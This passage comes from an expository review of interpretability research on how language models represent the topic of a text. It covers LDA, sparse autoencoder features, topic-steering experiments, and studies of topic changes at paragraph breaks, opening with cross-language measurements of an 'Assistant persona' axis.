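Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, computed the axis separately in 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. It was generally higher for languages with more text on the web (rank correlation 0.774), but Chinese was an exception at only 0.621.

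Random error can't explain the low value for Swahili. Two separate runs agreed at 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. If both languages had the same axis and the errors were independent, random error would lower their measured similarity only to about √(0.969 × 0.886) = 0.93. A systematic bias is harder to rule out, because an AI model translated all the prompts and no one checked the translations. Qwen also stayed fully in character less often in languages with little available text, so the answers Yoo and colleagues used may be less typical of those languages.

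The default Assistant was also further from the Assistant end of the English axis in every other language than in English, and generally more so in languages with little text. The same position on the axis can therefore mean ordinary behavior in Swahili and the beginning of a role in English. But when Yoo and colleagues steered away from the Assistant, using a language's own axis instead of the English one raised the rate of harmful answers by only 2.1 percentage points.

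## What the text is about: topic directions

A cookbook might interrupt its recipes with a page on tax law that includes the sentence "As for butter, the law exempts it." The theme of the book is cooking, the topic of the passage is tax law, and the sentence is about butter. All three are "topics", but a theme lasts for a whole document, a passage's topic for a few paragraphs, and what a sentence is about may change in the next sentence.

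The experiments below concern the topics of documents and passages. A test for sentence topics would have to keep the sentence fixed and change the question before it, as in the earlier example of the tiger and the panther.

### Many flags or one current topic

A model could represent topics as flags, with one direction per topic and any number of them on at once. Or it could have a single variable for the current topic, a subspace that holds one value at a time. In a program, the flags would be `cooking = True` and `tax_law = True`, and the variable would be `topic = "cooking"`. These two schemes lead to different predictions for a text that moves from cooking to tax law and back.

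| Point in the text | Bank of flags | One topic variable |
|---|---|---|
| Tax law begins | "Tax law" turns on, and "cooking" may stay on | "Tax law" replaces "cooking" |
| A sentence about the tax on restaurant meals | Both flags are on | One value, perhaps a new one such as "food taxes" |
| "The next step takes longer," which fits either topic | The flags may fade, since no word supports them | The value stays the same |
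| Cooking returns | "Cooking" turns on again, and "tax law" may stay on | "Cooking" replaces "tax law" |
| A researcher sets "tax law" during a recipe | The text mixes the two topics | The text switches to tax law |

These predictions apply to the vectors at the new words. The vectors at the recipe's words do not change. The difference between a bank of flags and a variable is one of degree, because flags can suppress one another. If only one flag could be on at a time, the bank would work like a variable with a fixed set of values.

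### A topic as a distribution over words

Statisticians had a precise definition of a topic long before transformers. In latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003, a topic is a probability distribution over words, and each document is a mixture of topics. The model generates each word by sampling a topic from the document's mixture and then a word from that topic's distribution.

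Suppose there are only three words, and a document is 75% cooking and 25% tax law.

| Word | Probability in cooking | Probability in tax law | Probability in the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| butter | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.55 |
| reduce | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.225 |
| income | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.225 |

Fitting LDA reverses this process by estimating the topics and mixtures from the words in many documents. In the example, an occurrence of "income" comes from tax law with probability two thirds (0.15/0.225), even though tax law makes up only a quarter of the document.

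LDA counts a document's words and ignores their order, so it can describe the document's theme but not where the topic changes. Other models give each paragraph a single topic. *Content Modeling Using Latent Permutations* (2014) gives the example of a document with the topics (2, 4, 4, 1, 1, 1, 1), which divide its seven paragraphs into three sections. In this notation, a text that goes from cooking to tax law and back is (1, 2, 1), as in the single-variable picture.

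In 2021, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues applied a similar idea to language models. They proposed that a model must infer the hidden "concept" behind a document to continue it coherently, and that it learns from examples in a prompt by inferring the concept they share. In LDA's terms, the probability of the next word is

p(word | text) = Σ p(word | topic) × p(topic | text)

where the sum runs over all topics. A model that predicts words this well behaves as if it had worked out the topic, but it need not store p(topic | text) anywhere, just as a chess program need not store its reason for preferring a move. Attention averages over earlier words, so many words about cooking can outweigh a few about taxes without any separate record of the topic. *Dynamics of Spontaneous Topic Changes in Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention* (2025) proves a related result for a simplified attention model.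 Under a condition on how often certain words occur, the probability that the model leaves the topic falls to zero as the input gets longer. A text that stays on topic is therefore not evidence of a topic variable.

### Are autoencoder features topics?

Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, start from LDA and replace its words with directions. They describe a document by its embedding, a single vector D that summarizes the text. Each document has a mixture of topics, as in LDA, and its embedding is the sum of many small contributions. Each contribution belongs to one topic and points roughly in that topic's direction. If the contributions are very many and very small, and closely follow their topics' directions, the embedding is approximately

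D = W·a + noise

where the columns of W are the topic directions and a lists the amount of each topic. The most probable amounts, given D, are the ones that minimize

‖D − W·a‖² / 2σ² + β(a₁ + a₂ + … + a_K)

with no amount below zero. Here σ is the size of the noise and β is a constant. The first term is the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty that many autoencoders use instead of TopK to keep most features off. Girrbach and Akata outline a similar derivation for TopK.

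They conclude that features are thematic components that combine to explain an embedding, and that a single feature may be a poor way to steer a model. One step of the derivation is questionable because replacing a document's actual topic shares with their expected values requires a large κ, but they set κ to 1 to obtain exactly this penalty. More importantly, the derivation only covers how to describe a vector, while steering depends on what later layers do with it.

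Their experiments support the part about themes. They trained autoencoders on document embeddings and merged the features into 50 to 500 topics. They then gave a language model five words from one topic and one from another, and asked it to pick the word that didn't belong. It succeeded 54% of the time with 50 topics and 40% with 500, compared with 45% and 32% when the topics came from the best of eight other topic models. Guessing would succeed about 17% of the time. But a separate embedding model produced the embeddings, one per document, so the results don't show how a language model represents the topic of a passage as it processes the text.

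Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025), in *Model Directions, Not Words*, instead keep LDA and replace the words with a language model's features:

1. Run each document through Gemma 2 9B and count the tokens at which each autoencoder feature in layer 10 is strongly active.
2. Fit LDA to these counts. Each topic is now a distribution over features, with a weight β(i) for feature i.
3. Add up the features' directions w(i), each multiplied by its weight, and scale the sum to length one. The result is the topic's steering vector s.
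4. While the model writes, remove the part of each activation that lies along s and put λ·s in its place.

The last step sets the reading along s to λ. It works like a swap with a value that the researcher chooses.

In texts of US congressional bills, for example, one topic combined features for immigration status, government policy and labor conditions. When steered toward this topic, the model continued the prompt "A text about" with a passage on people who have permission to enter the United States temporarily. Zheng and colleagues gave a judge model equal numbers of steered and unsteered texts and asked which one best fitted the topic. It chose a steered text 84–99% of the time, depending on the dataset, where 50% would be expected if steering had no effect.

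They report that the steered texts stayed fluent, but stronger steering raised perplexity. The original model's perplexity was about 6.2 on its own unsteered texts, 7.5 to 8.9 on texts steered at λ = 30, and 11 to 20 at λ = 50. The three strongest settings accounted for 80% of the wins. Some increase in perplexity is natural, because a text on a topic the model would not have chosen is less probable even if it is well written.

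Zheng and colleagues also measured the probability the model assigned to existing documents. Setting λ = 0, which erases the reading, made documents on the topic less probable than documents on other topics. This result gives better evidence than the steered texts do that the model ordinarily uses information along these directions. At higher strengths, vectors built from all of a topic's features favored on-topic documents more than vectors built from the top one, five or ten features did.

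The two papers conflict less than they appear to. Girrbach and Akata doubt that single features can steer a model, while Zheng and colleagues steer with weighted sums of many features. If a topic spans dozens of features, perhaps no single feature controls it, even though their sum does.

Neither paper shows whether the model has a single topic variable. The prompt "A text about" leaves the topic open, so steering did not have to displace an existing topic. The method also leaves the directions of other topics in place, except where they overlap with s.

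### What happens when steering adds a topic

In 2024, Anthropic steered a version of Claude with a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature. When a user asked it how to spend ten dollars, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. The answer was still about spending money, so steering had added the bridge to the question's topic without replacing it, as expected if topics are represented by a bank of flags, several of which can be on at once.

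Topic steering had uneven results in later experiments. In *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering*, Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2026) steered four small models toward medicine, finance and law. They gave each feature a score s(i) between 0 and 1 for how much more active it was on texts about the topic than on general text, then added α·s(i) to its activation.

The right strength α differed greatly between models. At α = 5, GPT-2 changed topic but Gemma-3-1B did not, because active features in Gemma-3-1B are typically about 160 times as strong as those in GPT-2. At α = 500, Gemma-3-1B wrote about companies and net profits. Scaling α by a model's average activation gave 93–99% of the improvement found by searching over strengths, which means much of the difference between models came from the scale of their activations.

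The table shows how often a separate classifier assigned GPT-2's texts to the intended topic.

| Topic | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 6% | 97% |
| Finance | 7% | 100% |
| Law | 11% | 42% |

These figures reflect the texts' vocabulary more than the quality of their writing. The sample text on finance is mostly a string of dollar amounts, and only about 8% of the word pairs in the finance texts were distinct. By another measure, the legal texts were the most similar to real texts on their topic, yet the classifier recognized fewer than half of them.

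Joshi and colleagues also propose a warning sign they call *contamination*. It is the average activation after steering, with each feature weighted by 1 − s(i), so it is high when features unrelated to the topic are very active. It reached 1.03 when Gemma-2 2B broke down under strong steering toward law. But on Gemma-3-1B it was nearly the same at a steering strength that had no effect (0.33) as at one that worked (0.30).

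Choosing features by when they are active assumes that they cause the same kind of text. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) describes a feature in Gemma-2-2B-it for which this is only partly true. The feature is most active when the model says that it is an AI and compares itself to humans. Steering against it reduced the share of texts with such statements from 97% to 61%, but also raised the share written in a collective voice ("we") from 6% to 100%. The steered texts were nearly as varied in vocabulary as the originals.

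A similar feature in Qwen3-1.7B gave a less clear result, because most of the steered texts repeated themselves. A search through the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen found no further clear case, so it is uncertain how common such features are.

The features in these experiments concern style more than topic, but steering them sometimes affected text on ordinary topics. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered Qwen against three features at once, labeled as philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos, which have no apparent connection to recipes. In 4 of 12 recipes for tomato soup, the model kept the format of a recipe but filled it with meaningless codes. Random directions that disturbed the activations equally did this in 2 of 400 recipes.

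In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, strengthening a feature for descriptions of what AI can do made its vocabulary appear in 50–80% of texts on unrelated tasks, such as recipes and explanations of car engines. Most of these texts weren't repetitive. The strengthened feature again looks like an added flag rather than a new value in a single variable.

### When the text changes topic

Evidence for a single topic variable is weak, even in experiments on texts that change topic. In 2004, Thomas Griffiths and colleagues combined a topic model with a model of grammar, reasoning that meaning stays similar over long stretches of text while grammar depends mostly on nearby words. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) used the same idea to look for topics. They trained a fifth of an autoencoder's features to stay similar from one token to the next and left the rest free to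 change.

They then joined four texts: a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an article about *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question. The most active features in Gemma-2-2b changed at the joins, but some stayed on in later, unrelated texts. That these features were smooth within each text is weak evidence about the model, because the autoencoder's training rewarded smoothness. The features that stayed on are more interesting because the autoencoder processes each position separately, so either the model's activations still carried something from the earlier text or the features responded to something in the new text that their labels don't describe. If the activations still carried the old topic, then topic fails the test that a new value should replace the old one.

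Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, gave each feature a memory of its own:

h(t) = λ·h(t−1) + (1 − λ)·a(t)

Here a(t) is the feature's activation at token t, h(t) is its remembered value, and each feature has its own λ, learned in training. (This λ is unrelated to the steering strength above.) A cosmology feature in Gemma-2-2B has λ = 0.918, so 43% of a remembered value remains after 10 tokens and about 1% after 50.

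Luo and colleagues joined exam questions from five subjects and trained a probe to identify the current subject at every token. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored 0.80 using the 1% of features with the longest memories, 0.56 using a random 1%, and 0.83 using all features. A few slow features contain most of the available information about the subject, and the autoencoder found them without subject labels.

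But the memory is part of the autoencoder, not the language model. When Luo and colleagues added a running average with λ = 0.9 to the features of an ordinary autoencoder, the score for all features rose from 0.79 to 0.91. Much of the tracking can therefore happen outside the language model, as it did in the decoder that located people and objects from word vectors alone.

Another experiment by Luo and colleagues supports the idea of a bank of flags. For each feature, they identified the eight others most often active near it. These groups had themes such as sports or family. They then followed one exam text with another on either the same subject or a different one. The group was more active when the subject stayed the same, and the difference lasted up to 256 tokens. The original feature showed a smaller difference, and random features showed none. Information about the subject is evidently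 distributed over groups of features. But the second text also contains words typical of its subject, so the experiment doesn't show that the model carries the topic forward.

The best evidence for replacement comes from paragraph breaks. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) had Gemma-2-9B write two paragraphs on different topics. They copied one token's activations at every layer into a context that contained only a paragraph break, and let the model continue. If the activations contain the next topic, the continuation should resemble the second paragraph. The table shows the similarity for a text that moves from blockchain to ancient Mayan architecture.

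| Where the activations came from | Similarity to the blockchain paragraph | Similarity to the architecture paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Before the break | 0.45–0.55 | 0.05–0.15 |
| At the break | 0.20–0.30 | 0.50–0.60 |
| After the break | 0.10–0.20 | 0.70–0.80 |

Across 20 pairs of topics, similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. This looks like one value replacing another. Because the researchers copied activations instead of training a probe, the model itself must have been able to use the information in them.

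However, the copied vector contains everything the model had computed at that token, including its prediction of the next word. If that word is "Mayan", the model will probably write about the Maya even if the vector holds no separate record of the topic. In a related experiment with Llama-3.2-3B, copying the activations at the break produced text with a similarity of 0.43 to the real next paragraph. Showing the model that paragraph's first five tokens did somewhat better, at 0.50, and a blank context gave 0.20.

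The next word is probably only part of the explanation. Pochinkov and colleagues asked a model to write about cleaning a house and then about either kidney disease or monster trucks. At the break between the two topics, they combined the lower layers' activations from one version with the upper layers' activations from the other. Layers 25 to 35 of 42 had the largest effect on which topic the model wrote about, while the final layer, which most directly determines the next word, had a smaller effect. Something in the middle layers therefore helps select the topic of the next paragraph. It could be a topic variable, a set of flags or a plan for the first few words, but copying whole layers cannot show which.
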